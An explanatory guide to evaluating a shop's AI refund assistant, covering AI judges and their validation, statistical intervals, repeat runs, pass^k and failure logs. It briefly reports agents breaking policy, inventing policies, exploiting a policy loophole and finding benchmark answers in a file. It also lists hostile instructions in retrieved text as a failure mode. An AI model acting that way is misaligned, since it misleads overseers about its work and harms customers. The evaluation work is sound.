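Code costs almost nothing to run and gives the same answer every time, but a search of the last message for "tomorrow" would miss "you'll have it by the morning". An AI judge can usually recognise both as the same promise, though it sometimes gets this wrong. The expert can settle questions the policy leaves open, but would need 30 hours to read the week's 3,000 sessions, even at 100 traces an hour. Anthropic recommends using code where possible and AI judges where necessary, with people checking a limited number of results.

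Good evidence supports grading with code when code can answer the question. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, ran 2,160 simulated airline and retail sessions. An AI judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it graded a session twice, but it agreed with a check of the final database only 56.2% of the time. In 11 sessions, human annotators confirmed that the agent had changed a record when the policy allowed no change. The judge passed at least ten of these, even when given the policy document. A stronger judge passed six without the policy. When given the policy, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct sessions.

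A simple code check caught all 11. It compared whether the test case called for a database change with whether one happened. This requires an answer key, so the shop could use it on its evaluation dataset but not on live sessions. It would also pass a refund against the wrong order, because it doesn't check what changed.

### When the steps matter

Checking the outcome usually works better than requiring a fixed sequence of steps, because different steps can lead to the same correct result, such as a refund. But outcome checks can also be too rigid. In one test Anthropic describes, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy that got the simulated customer a better result than the answer key allowed, so the test marked it as a failure.

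Grading needs to cover the assistant's steps when skipping one can do harm that the final database doesn't show. For example, a refund record looks the same whether or not the assistant checked who was asking for the refund. Grading code can require a successful identity check any time before the first refund call, without prescribing the rest of the sequence. It can also fail any session in which the assistant opened another customer's record.

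Studies that grade the steps find many violations in sessions with correct outcomes. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) used GPT-5 to grade sessions from three models on τ-bench's airline and retail tasks. Between 27% and 78% of the sessions that the benchmark counted as successes had at least one fault, such as a disallowed action or an invented policy. When sessions with these faults no longer counted as successes, Mistral-Large-3's success rate in retail fell from 68% to 16%, below Kimi-K2-Thinking's, which fell from 61% to 27%.

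People read all 131 of the airline successes that the judge had flagged and agreed with about 94% of the flags. That doesn't show how many faults the judge missed. The faults also varied in seriousness, and leaving a customer's question unanswered counted as much as breaking a rule. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) also grouped minor and serious faults together. It found a procedural violation in 48 of 58 sessions with perfect outcome scores, but some violations were as minor as not using a required tool. Im cites an audit of airline tasks that used a narrower measure and found that 8 to 17% of the calls that changed data broke the policy even though the final database was correct. That figure is probably more relevant to a company worried about skipped identity checks.

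### Pass or fail, or a score out of five?

In *AI Evals*, Husain and Shankar recommend pass or fail verdicts over numeric scores. They argue that graders disagree about the difference between a 3 and a 4 and choose middle scores to avoid hard decisions, and that detecting a change in scores takes larger samples. In *Product Evals in Three Simple Steps*, Yan adds that stakeholders sometimes ask for detailed scores so they can move the pass mark later, but in his experience none ever has. To judge which of two messages is clearer, he prefers win, lose or tie.

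People can use five-point scales fairly consistently if the rubric is good. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), three annotators scored 200 complaint-handling conversations for fairness. Their average Spearman correlations, which equal 1 when two people rank everything in the same order, were between 0.77 and 0.83. But if one person always scores a point lower than another, they can rank the conversations identically and still disagree about which ones reach a pass mark of 4.

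Anthropic argues for partial credit because a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to issue the refund is better than one that fails immediately, and a single verdict doesn't show the difference. The shop can record that difference by splitting the toaster case into five pass-or-fail checks, one each for the identity check, the photo, the confirmation, the refund record and the last message.

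Averaging those checks can mislead, though. Suppose version A of the assistant always skips the identity check and gets everything else right, for an average of 80%. Version B passes all five checks in 70% of runs, and in the other 30% it passes only the identity check before giving up, for an average of 76%. Version A scores higher without ever completing an acceptable session. The shop should decide whether to release a version based on the share of runs that pass every check, and use the individual checks to find out what went wrong.

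### How to validate an AI judge

The assistant's most common failure was asking for something the customer had already given. Recognising this takes some judgement, so the engineer writes a prompt for an AI judge that checks only for this failure. Husain and Shankar, like Yan, advise against having one judge check for many kinds of failure, because such a judge is harder to align with human verdicts. The judge gets the messages and a list of uploaded files, but not the whole trace, since irrelevant material can make its verdicts less accurate. Anthropic suggests letting a judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks the information to decide.

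The engineer then needs sessions that the shop's expert has already marked. Husain and Shankar recommend 100 to 200 for each failure mode, in three separate portions:

| Portion | Share | Use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt examples | 10–20% | The engineer can paste these into the judge's prompt |
| Tuning | 40–45% | The engineer compares verdicts, studies disagreements and revises the prompt |
| Final test | 40–45% | The engineer runs the judge on these once, after the last revision |

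The engineer keeps the final test separate so that revisions can't fit the prompt to it. Husain and Shankar want 30 to 50 passes and 30 to 50 failures in both the tuning and test portions. Thirty of each requires at least 134 labels and fifty of each requires at least 223, which is more than one would expect from their total.

The shop's expert labels 240 sessions, half of them failures. About 15% of sessions contain this failure, so finding 120 failures at random would mean reading around 800 sessions. The engineer instead searches for likely cases, such as sessions where the assistant mentions a photo after the customer has uploaded one. This is risky because failures that are easy to search for may also be easy for the judge to recognise.

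During tuning, the engineer finds that the judge fails sessions where the assistant asks the customer to confirm an order number, even though the policy requires this. The engineer fixes the problem by adding a sentence to the prompt. In the final test, the judge passes 49 of the 50 good sessions and fails 30 of the 50 bad ones. Its true positive rate (TPR), the share of good sessions it passes, is 98%. Its true negative rate (TNR), the share of bad sessions it fails, is 60%. Some guides, including *AI Evals*, treat failure as the "positive" result, which swaps the two names.

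### Why high agreement can mean little

This judge agreed with the expert on 79 of the 100 test sessions. On live sessions, where about 14% are failures, it would agree about 93% of the time, because most sessions are good and it rarely misgrades good sessions. A judge that passed every session would agree 86% of the time and never find a failure.

Cohen's kappa adjusts for the agreement that two graders would reach by chance:

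κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if each grader gave out as many passes and failures as it actually did, but at random. In the shop's final test, half the sessions are true passes, so *p*ₑ is 50% and kappa is (0.79 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.58. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Yan considers anything above 0.7 excellent.

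Kappa can still be higher for the worse judge. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compared two judges on 1,000 responses, 83 of which broke a safety rule. The table adds a hypothetical judge that passes every response, and kappas calculated from the paper's counts.

| | Judge A | Judge B | Passes everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Violations caught, out of 83 | 63 | 47 | 0 |
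| Good responses wrongly failed, out of 917 | 133 | 69 | 0 |
| Raw agreement | 85% | 90% | 92% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0 |
| Average of TPR and TNR | 81% | 75% | 50% |

The useless judge scores highest on raw agreement. It scores lowest on kappa, but judge B scores higher than judge A. Kappa also depends on how common failures are. If half the responses had been violations, judge A's kappa would have been 0.61 with the same TPR and TNR.

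Collot and colleagues prefer judge A because they want to compare how often different models misbehave. When a product improves, the change in the judge's pass rate equals the true change multiplied by TPR + TNR − 1, a quantity called Youden's J. The shop's judge has a J of 0.58, so a true improvement of 5 percentage points would appear as 2.9. A team that has to read every flagged response might reasonably choose judge B, because judge A finds 16 more violations but also raises 64 more false alarms.

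### Correcting a pass rate for the judge's mistakes

Suppose the judge grades a week's 3,000 sessions and passes 90%. Some of those passes are failures that it missed, and some of its failures are good sessions. The observed rate combines correct passes with missed failures:

observed = true pass rate × TPR + (1 − true pass rate) × (1 − TNR)

Solving for the true pass rate gives a correction that epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

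true pass rate = (observed + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

For the shop, this is (0.90 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.98 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.50 / 0.58, or about 86%, so the real failure rate is near 14%, not 10%. As a check, 86.2% of 3,000 is 2,586 good sessions, of which the judge passes about 2,534. It also passes 40% of the 414 bad ones, about 166, for a total of 2,700 passes.

With this TPR and TNR, the uncorrected rate overstates the true pass rate when the true rate is below about 95% and understates it above that. If the assistant's true pass rate were 98%, the uncorrected rate would be about 97%.

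The corrected figure is also less certain than it looks, because the TPR and TNR each come from only 50 sessions. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a 95% confidence interval that accounts for this, which for the shop runs from about 80% to 98%. Grading more sessions with the AI judge would hardly narrow the interval, since most of the uncertainty comes from the TPR, which was estimated from 50 sessions with a single mistake. The paper's rule for dividing up the labels suggests labelling two or three passes for every failure here, instead of equal numbers.

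If the expert had just read 100 random sessions and found 14 failures, the interval would have been narrower, about 78% to 91%. Lee and colleagues examined when a corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels. None of seven judges was more precise on Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's preferences between pairs of answers, but an inexpensive judge was on an easier benchmark. The shop's judge is still useful for finding sessions worth reading. The shop can also reuse the judge's TPR and TNR next week, while a human estimate would need another 100 labels.

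Reusing them is safe only if the judge keeps making mistakes at the same rates. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes a case where the rates differed between models. On a set of biology questions, Google's Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. In the judge's raw verdicts, Gemma was 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models with the same TPR and TNR widened the gap to 33 points. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but 0.09 on Gemma's, and dividing by a small J magnifies any error. So when the shop changes the assistant's model, the expert should label some of the new model's sessions before anyone compares pass rates.

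### Biases and blind spots

The shop's judge would miss 40% of repeated questions, which fits a pattern in *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026). They studied the judge built into their company's ordering agent for a Singapore coffee brand. That judge was better at recognising defects visible in a single reply, such as the wrong language, than defects that depend on several messages. In one conversation, for example, a customer mentioned a dairy allergy just before confirming the order.

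Their check for whether a session passes missed defects for a different reason. It reported no failures in 100 generated conversations, in which human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. But in a set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, and 114 of those notes described problems with the cart or with confirming an order. Because the judge's form had only three categories, it filed 113 of the 114 under "brand voice", and the check never used the judge's scores. The correction formula doesn't work for a check that passes everything, because its TPR is 100% and its TNR is 0, which makes the formula zero divided by zero. A planted failure would reveal the problem, as with other checks that fail silently.

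AI judges may also approve answers too readily. Zhang and colleagues report that *Beyond Consensus* (2025), a study of this "agreeableness bias", found true negative rates below 25%, meaning that judges correctly rejected fewer than a quarter of bad answers. Such a judge can still have high raw agreement because most answers in a typical test are good.

AI judges can also be biased by features that shouldn't affect the verdict. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested for 12 such biases, including a preference for longer answers and for answers in a particular position. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was still susceptible, scoring 10.2% overall on the paper's measure, compared with 35.2% for the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo. Newer models may do better. For position bias, Yan suggests running each comparison twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and counting it as a tie if the winner changes.

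*Judging the Judges* (2026) found that four of five AI judges strongly preferred answers with headings and bullet points to plain prose with the same content. People didn't prefer them as strongly, though the human comparison used only 30 pairs. A shop that used such a judge to choose its assistant's wording could send customers bulleted lists they don't want.

A judge may also favour its own model's answers. Husain and Shankar think the product and the judge can usually use the same model for a narrow pass-or-fail question, as long as the judge's true positive and true negative rates remain high on the final test.

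Judges can do very well on specific questions. In *iPrefBench* (2026), which tests agents that operate phones, a judge using detailed criteria for each task agreed with human annotators on 97% of 100 sessions (kappa 0.94). In *iOSWorld* (2026), which also tests phone agents, people and the judge disagreed on 148 individual criteria. The judge was too lenient in 79 cases and too strict in 69, so its mistakes largely cancelled out in the overall pass rate. These results don't contradict Im's 56%, because the judges answered different questions with different information. A published agreement figure is therefore a poor guide to how well a judge will do on the shop's refunds.

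Many teams don't check their judges this carefully. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found that studies used a median of two human evaluators, and only one study tested for bias by race, gender or social status.

### Human graders make mistakes too

Human graders can disagree or make mistakes, although everything above treats the expert's verdict as correct. Yan often sees kappas of only 0.2 to 0.3 between human graders, and says reviewers tired after hundreds of samples can miss up to half the defects. These are one practitioner's observations, not backed by a published count. The best evidence of disagreement comes from questions of taste. In *Judging the Judges*, people's agreement on the 30 pairs was 0.53, barely above chance for a choice between two options.

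A judge can't be expected to match people more closely than they match each other. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) objects to comparing a judge with a single combined human label, because that hides how divided the people were. The paper groups items by how much the human graders agreed, then compares the judge within each group with a grader whose label was held back. If the judge disagrees with the shop's staff mostly on sessions that also divide the staff, the definition of failure probably needs work. If it disagrees on sessions where the staff are unanimous, the fault is more likely in the judge.

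Husain and Shankar advise people to label sessions independently before discussing them. When labels differ, they should find the part of the definition that caused the dispute, rewrite it and relabel the sessions it affects. The engineer should also have the expert reread sessions where the judge disagreed with the expert's label. If the expert overlooked a repeated question that the judge caught, the final test counts the judge's correct verdict as a false alarm, which makes the TPR look too low.

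The shop can roughly estimate how many failures its reviewers miss by having two of them read the same sessions separately. Suppose the first finds 12 failures, the second finds 10, and 8 appear on both lists. The second reviewer found 8 of the first reviewer's 12, or two thirds. If the second reviewer's 10 are also two thirds of all the failures, there are about 15. The two reviewers found 14 between them, so they probably missed at least one. The true total is likely to be higher than 15, because a failure that is hard for one person to spot is usually hard for the other too.

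## How many test cases and repeat runs are enough?

Suppose the refund assistant passes 90 of 100 test cases. Another 100 cases of the same kind would probably give a slightly different score, such as 87 or 93. Statisticians call this variation sampling error, and they measure it with the standard error:

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

where *p* is the pass rate and *n* is the number of cases. Here it is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100), or 3 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors either side of 90% gives a 95% confidence interval of about 84% to 96%. If the engineer repeated the exercise many times with fresh cases, about 95% of such intervals should contain the true pass rate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the standard error and the number of questions with every score.

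The interval narrows in proportion to the square root of *n*, so the shop needs four times as many cases to halve its width. With the same pass rate, 400 cases would give an interval of about 87% to 93%.

The simple formula works badly on small test sets. For 18 passes out of 20, it gives a range of 77% to 103%, and for 20 out of 20, it gives 100% to 100%, as if the assistant could never fail. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated many test sets with known pass rates and found that with 100 cases, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which standard statistics software can calculate. The Wilson interval is 83% to 94% for 90 passes out of 100, and 70% to 97% for 18 out of 20.

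A small set, such as the 20 to 50 cases Anthropic suggests starting with, can still be enough early on. If a change raises the number of passes from 10 to 25 out of 30, the engineer hardly needs statistics to see the improvement. Mature products may need bigger sets.

All these intervals also depend on the cases resembling what customers ask. The shop built many of its cases from past failures, so its pass rate doesn't estimate how often real customers succeed, no matter how many cases it has. The engineer needs randomly chosen live sessions to estimate that.

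### What a clean result can rule out

If the assistant handles 300 independent cases without a failure, its true failure rate could still be close to 1%. At a 1% failure rate, the chance of 300 successes in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. More generally, after *n* independent cases with no failures, the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three.

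Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that don't appear in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30, and also advises checking how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects. The shop should likewise check how reliably its graders catch failures. If an AI judge misses 40% of failures, 300 passes in a row rule out only failure rates above about 1.7%.

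| Failure rate to rule out | Clean cases needed | Cost at 7p each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 150 | £10.50 |
| 1% | 300 | £21 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | £210 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | £2,100 |

The shop can afford to run 30,000 cases, but it has no practical way to write that many independent ones. It therefore can't use tests alone to show that the assistant sends money to a stranger less than once in 10,000 requests. It would do better to have the refund tool block such payments and to check every live refund with a query.

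The rule also applies to repeat runs of a single case. A case that fails 26% of the time still has about a 5% chance of passing ten times in a row. If a bug used to appear in nine runs out of ten, ten passes are good evidence that the engineer has fixed it, but weak evidence that it will never come back.

### Comparing two versions

The engineer edits the instructions and runs the old and new versions once each on the same 200 cases. The old version passes 160 and the new one passes 168, a gain of four percentage points. Treating the two scores as separate samples gives a 95% interval for the gain of roughly −3.5 to +11.5 points, which is too wide to be much use.

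But because both versions ran on the same cases, the engineer can compare them case by case:

| | New version passes | New version fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old version passes | 156 | 4 |
| Old version fails | 12 | 28 |

Only the 16 cases with different results help show which version is better. If the versions were equally good, each of the 16 would be as likely to be a fix as a break. An exact sign test calculates the chance of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4 in either direction, which is about 0.08. This chance, called the p-value, is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the difference is not statistically significant by that standard.

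The standard error of the case-by-case differences gives an interval of about 0.1 to 7.9 points, which just excludes zero. This conflicts with the exact test because the approximation is unreliable with only 16 changed results. Still, the interval is about half as wide as the unpaired one, and the shop would need nearly four times as many cases to get the same precision from separate samples. Miller calls the benefit of pairing "free" because it requires no extra runs.

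The edit may still have helped despite a p-value of 0.08. Four points remains the best estimate of the gain, and the engineer might reasonably release the new version if the four broken cases are harmless. If the new version skips the identity check in one of them, the engineer shouldn't release it, whatever the p-value. Trying many edits also produces lucky results, since about one in twenty edits that do nothing will have a p-value below 0.05 by chance.

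Before running a comparison, the engineer can estimate how many cases it needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference *δ* at the 0.05 threshold, Miller's formula is approximately:

*n* = 7.85 × *v* / *δ*²

where *v* is the variance of the case-by-case differences. With one run per version, *v* is close to the share of cases whose result changes, which is 16/200 or 0.08 here. Detecting a four-point gain would take about 390 cases, and a two-point gain about 1,570. In Miller's own example, with somewhat more varied differences, detecting three points takes 969. The shop's 200 cases are therefore suitable for finding large changes and particular broken cases, but not for choosing between two versions of similar quality.

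Some of the 16 changes may also be run-to-run noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) checks for this by comparing two samples from the same model, where any difference must be due to chance. The engineer could likewise run the old version twice. If 14 results change between those two runs, most of the 16 changes between versions are probably noise too.

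### Why related cases count for less

Suppose the shop's 200 cases consist of 20 requests, each worded in ten ways. If the assistant misunderstands the policy on split payments, it will probably fail all ten versions of the gift-card request. In the extreme case, where all ten wordings of a request always give the same result, the shop has only 20 independent cases. At a pass rate of 90%, the simple formula gives a margin of about 4 percentage points either way, but the true margin is about 13.

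Results for different wordings usually agree only partly. Survey statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent cases as *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*), where *n* is the total number of cases, *m* is the size of each group and *ρ* is the correlation between results in the same group. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.3, the 200 cases are equivalent to about 54 independent ones. The same correction applies to the rule of three.

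Allowing for groups of related questions can make standard errors much larger. Miller found that this adjustment made them three times as large for a reading test with many questions about each passage, and nearly twice as large for a set of maths questions translated into several languages.

A practical solution is to resample whole groups, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* does. The engineer draws 20 requests at random from the original 20, allowing repeats, and keeps all ten wordings of each. The engineer then calculates the pass rate, repeats the process thousands of times, and uses the middle 95% of the pass rates as the interval. The Python library *evalci* (2026) provides paired and grouped calculations for evals. Bowyer and colleagues found that even corrected intervals could be too narrow when there were very few groups, so writing more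 distinct requests is still better.

### More cases or more runs?

Running the same case several times reduces noise, but it doesn't add a new case. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) illustrates the difference with 20 simulated tasks, each run 20 times, with an average success rate of 48%. Treating the 400 results as independent gives a 95% interval of about 43% to 53%. The correct interval, which treats them as 20 tasks, is 34% to 63%, nearly three times as wide.

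The reason is that a score's variance has two sources:

variance of the score = (variance between cases + run-to-run variance / *K*) / *n*

where *K* is the number of runs per case. Extra runs reduce only the run-to-run part, while extra cases reduce both. If the true success rates of the cases are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, a second run of every case cuts the variance by a third, and four runs cut it by half. Even unlimited runs can't cut it by more than two thirds. Doubling the number of cases halves it straight away.

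The shop should spend its effort on new cases if it wants to estimate how the assistant will handle new kinds of request. Repeat runs are better for checking whether the assistant still handles the 200 requests in the regression set, because that check doesn't involve sampling new requests. A repeat run also costs only 7p, while a new case takes up an expert's time.

A single run can mislead even on a large test set. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran 12 combinations of model, harness and temperature ten times each on the 500 coding problems in SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination, so a reported gain of two or three points could easily be luck. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), they calculated that detecting a two-point gain takes about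 9 runs and a one-point gain about 36. The models were fairly weak by current standards, so stronger ones may vary by different amounts.

Setting the temperature to zero didn't remove this variation. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to get steadier scores, because that changes the behaviour being tested. It can also turn a case the assistant usually passes into one it always passes, which hides the occasional failures that customers would see. The shop should test at the temperature the assistant uses with customers.

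### pass@k and pass^k

Repeat runs can also show how consistently the assistant succeeds. Engineers use two measures for this. pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all *k* succeed. For a task with success probability *p*, and independent attempts:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

pass^k = *p*ᵏ

Anthropic suggests pass@k for tools that need only one success, such as a program that proposes several solutions and tests them, and pass^k for agents that customers expect to work every time.

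An average success rate can't distinguish between these two assistants:

| | Succeeds 75% of the time on every task | Always succeeds on three quarters of tasks, never on the rest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average success | 75% | 75% |
| pass@3 | 98% | 75% |
| pass^3 | 42% | 75% |

If 3,000 customers each make one request, either assistant will fail about 750 of them, but consistent failures are easier to deal with. If an assistant always fails on split payments, the engineer can send those cases to staff until there is a fix, whereas random failures across all requests leave no obvious group to send.

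Real agents usually fall somewhere in between. One of the coding agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested succeeded in 34.4% of single attempts, with a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If its chance of success had been the same on every problem, its pass@5 would have been about 88% and its pass^5 only 0.5%. It was therefore much better at some problems than others, but it also solved many of them only some of the time. A newer example is *ORAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents on operations research, the mathematics of planning and allocating resources. In three runs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 47 of 107 tasks at least once and 14 every time.

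The engineer has to calculate these measures for each task and then average them, because raising the overall average to the power *k* would wrongly treat all tasks as equally hard. Raising each task's observed success rate to the power *k* also tends to overestimate pass^k when there are few runs. If a task succeeds in *c* of *N* runs, the unbiased estimate is the share of all possible groups of *k* runs in which every run succeeded:

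pass^k estimate = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*N*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With 8 successes in 10 runs, C(8, 3) is 56 and C(10, 3) is 120, so the estimate of pass^3 is 47%. Cubing 80% would give 51%.

Comparing the two measures can also help explain an improvement. Milletarì and Kundu compared a model before and after extra training on 507 business tasks in five fields. Its average success rate rose by 4 to 15 percentage points, depending on the field, but the share of tasks it could solve at least once in 20 attempts hardly changed. The training seems mainly to have made it more dependable on tasks it could already solve. Even in banking support, which had the largest average gain, 28 of the 104 tasks had a lower success rate than before, though some of those drops were probably due to chance.

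### How consistent and robust are current agents?

In one of the broadest studies of this question, Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models on 165 tasks from GAIA, a set of questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning, and on the 26 τ-bench airline tasks without known errors. They ran each task five times unchanged and also had GPT-4o reword each request in five ways. In other tests, they made tools fail with a probability of 20%, or changed details such as date formats and field names.

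Their measure of outcome consistency is the average over all tasks of:

(2*p̂* − 1)²

where *p̂* is the share of a task's runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if all five runs give the same result, 0.36 if they split four to one, and 0.04 if they split three to two. Constant failure scores as highly as constant success, so the measure is only useful alongside accuracy. Scores based on different numbers of runs aren't directly comparable either. A task with a true success rate of 50% would score 0.2 on average with five runs, but closer to 0 with many.

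Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA lists outcome consistency scores between 0.58 and 0.84. An agent would score 0.84 if it gave the same result all five times on three quarters of the tasks and split four to one on the rest. The most accurate agent (79.2%) and the least accurate (12.9%) both scored 0.84, the latter because it failed so regularly. This may partly explain why the study found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs.

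Agents were also better at repeating the same mix of actions than at repeating them in the same order. Some of this gap is inevitable, since two runs with identical sequences must also have identical mixes. The order hardly matters for most of the refund assistant's work, but checking a customer's identity after issuing the refund, even occasionally, would be a serious problem.

The study measures robustness by dividing accuracy under changed conditions by ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. If accuracy falls from 80% to 68% when requests are reworded, the score is 0.85. On GAIA, 14 of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their accuracy when tools failed, but only two did so when requests were reworded. Rewording lowered accuracy less on τ-bench, possibly because the airline agents had fewer possible actions and so fewer ways to go wrong.

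*ReliabilityBench* (2026), which covers scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping, found the opposite: tool faults did more damage than rewording. The results may depend on which faults the researchers chose and how often those faults occurred. The shop should test both rewording and tool faults, using faults its own payment system has had.

The Princeton study used only two sets of tasks and one harness for each, and another harness could produce different results. With 26 airline tasks, an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 15 points either way, so small differences between models on those tasks mean little. Rabanser and colleagues warn that testing at temperature zero may overstate the reliability of agents that need a higher temperature to perform best.

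Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, describes two corrections to the preprint. The original formula gave a consistency score of 0 to every task without a unanimous result, which made agents look less consistent than they were. The team also blocked three ways agents could find the GAIA answers, including a file that contained them. The newest models on the dashboard are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Claude Opus 5, a later model, was still inconsistent on Li and colleagues' business tasks.

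### Would a capable enough agent make these measures redundant?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability should be measured separately because a capable agent is sure to be reliable only at perfect accuracy, and current agents are far from that on realistic tasks. Below perfect accuracy, two agents with the same score can fail in very different ways, as in the example of the two assistants at 75%.

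The objection is stronger than this reply suggests, because the formula ties consistency to accuracy. An agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts can score as low as 0.25 for consistency, but one that succeeds in 95% can't score below 0.81, however its failures are distributed. So when accuracy and consistency rise together, some of the gain in consistency is automatic.

Even at 98% accuracy, the assistant would get 60 of the week's 3,000 requests wrong, and the engineer would need to know whether those failures had a common cause. A high score on the shop's own test cases also wouldn't show what happens when customers word their requests differently or the payment system goes down.

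## How are recurring failures fixed and kept from coming back?

A customer tells the shop that it refunded her twice for one pair of curtains, £62 each time. In the trace, the assistant calls the refund tool, receives a timeout error after 30 seconds, and calls it again. The first refund had gone through, but the confirmation never arrived.

Few customers report being refunded too much, so the engineer searches for orders where the refunds add up to more than the customer paid. The query finds six such orders from the past four weeks, including hers. In that time the shop handled 12,000 requests, and the refund call timed out in 40 of them. The payment provider's records show that nine of those 40 refunds went through despite the timeout. In six of the nine, the assistant called the tool again and the customer received the money twice.

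To reproduce the bug, the engineer builds a stand-in refund tool that records a payment in a test database and then returns the timeout error. Out of 20 runs, the assistant pays the refund twice in 12 runs and three times in one. In the other seven, it looks up the refund before doing anything else. An engineer who ran the test only once would have had about a one-in-three chance of missing the bug.

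### The failure log

The engineer opens an entry in the failure log, which has one entry for each failure mode. Later reports of the same problem go into that entry, so nobody investigates it twice.

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Name | Pays the same refund more than once |
| Evidence | The customer's report, six trace numbers and the query that found them |
| Expected result | One refund for each returned item |
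| Versions | The model, instructions and refund tool in use at the time |
| Exposure | 6 failures in 12,000 requests; 6 in 40 timeouts |
| Reproduction | 13 of 20 runs with the stand-in tool |
| Severity | £310 lost so far, with no limit on the number of payments |
| Cause | The tool treats every call as a new refund, and the assistant can't tell a failed payment from a lost confirmation |
| Fix and tests | Added when they exist |
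| Condition for closing | No double payment in at least 20 further timeouts |
| Owner | The reliability engineer, with a payments developer |

Exposure is the amount of use in which the failure could have happened. Six double payments in 40 timeouts is a rate of 15%, though six in 12,000 requests would make the bug look negligible. If the payment provider had a bad week with 400 timeouts, the shop could expect about 60 double payments.

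Pan and colleagues give a real example of how exposure changes a comparison. They analysed records of self-driving cars on Californian roads from December 2017 to November 2019, counting each time a car left autonomous mode. Waymo had 224 of these events and Zoox had 58. But Waymo's cars had driven about 2.7 million miles and Zoox's about 98,000, so Zoox had about seven times as many events per mile. For agents, Pan and colleagues suggest measuring exposure in hours of work or tool calls. Without exposure figures, a collection of incident stories can help engineers classify causes but can't give them a failure rate.

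### Ranking failures by severity and frequency

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a method for finding failures before they happen. A team goes through a process step by step and lists how each step could fail, why it would fail, what the effect would be, and how anyone would notice. Reliability engineers developed it in the late 1950s for military equipment. The kettle refund table, which lists eight steps and what can go wrong at each, is the beginning of an FMEA.

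Pan and colleagues adapt the method to AI by adding failures that ordinary equipment doesn't have, such as invented facts, outdated memories and hostile instructions in retrieved text. They also sort failures into four levels: technical parts, the agent's loop of decisions and actions, the agent's behavior, and the wider network of agents and people. One incident can involve several levels. The lost confirmation is a technical failure, while calling the tool again without checking is a failure of the loop. They list error spikes and unusually long sessions as warning signs of tool failures. They suggest controls such as a circuit breaker, which is software that stops calling a service while it is failing.

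A traditional FMEA team then scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, probability and difficulty of detection, and multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number. Here is a simpler version for the refund assistant, with invented scores for severity and frequency only:

| Failure mode | Severity | Frequency | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counts the 30 days from the order date | 6 | 5 | 30 |
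| Asks for something the customer already gave | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| Can't send a return label | 3 | 7 | 21 |
| Pays the same refund more than once | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| Shows a customer somebody else's address | 10 | 1 | 10 |

The worst failure ranks last, below a missing return label. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, explain that multiplying such scores is invalid because they only put failures in order. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. Very different failures can also tie, since severity 3 and probability 8 give the same result as severity 8 and probability 3.

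Multiplying a real probability by a real cost would be legitimate. Suppose a repeated question costs the shop 50p in goodwill and happens 450 times a week, or £225 a week. If showing somebody's address costs £50,000 and happens once in 100,000 requests, the average cost at 3,000 requests a week is £1,500 a week. The scores of 3 and 10 did not reflect that one failure costs 100,000 times as much as the other. But the shop can't reliably estimate a one-in-100,000 probability from its own records, so it makes more sense to set a severity above which every failure needs a control, however rare it is.

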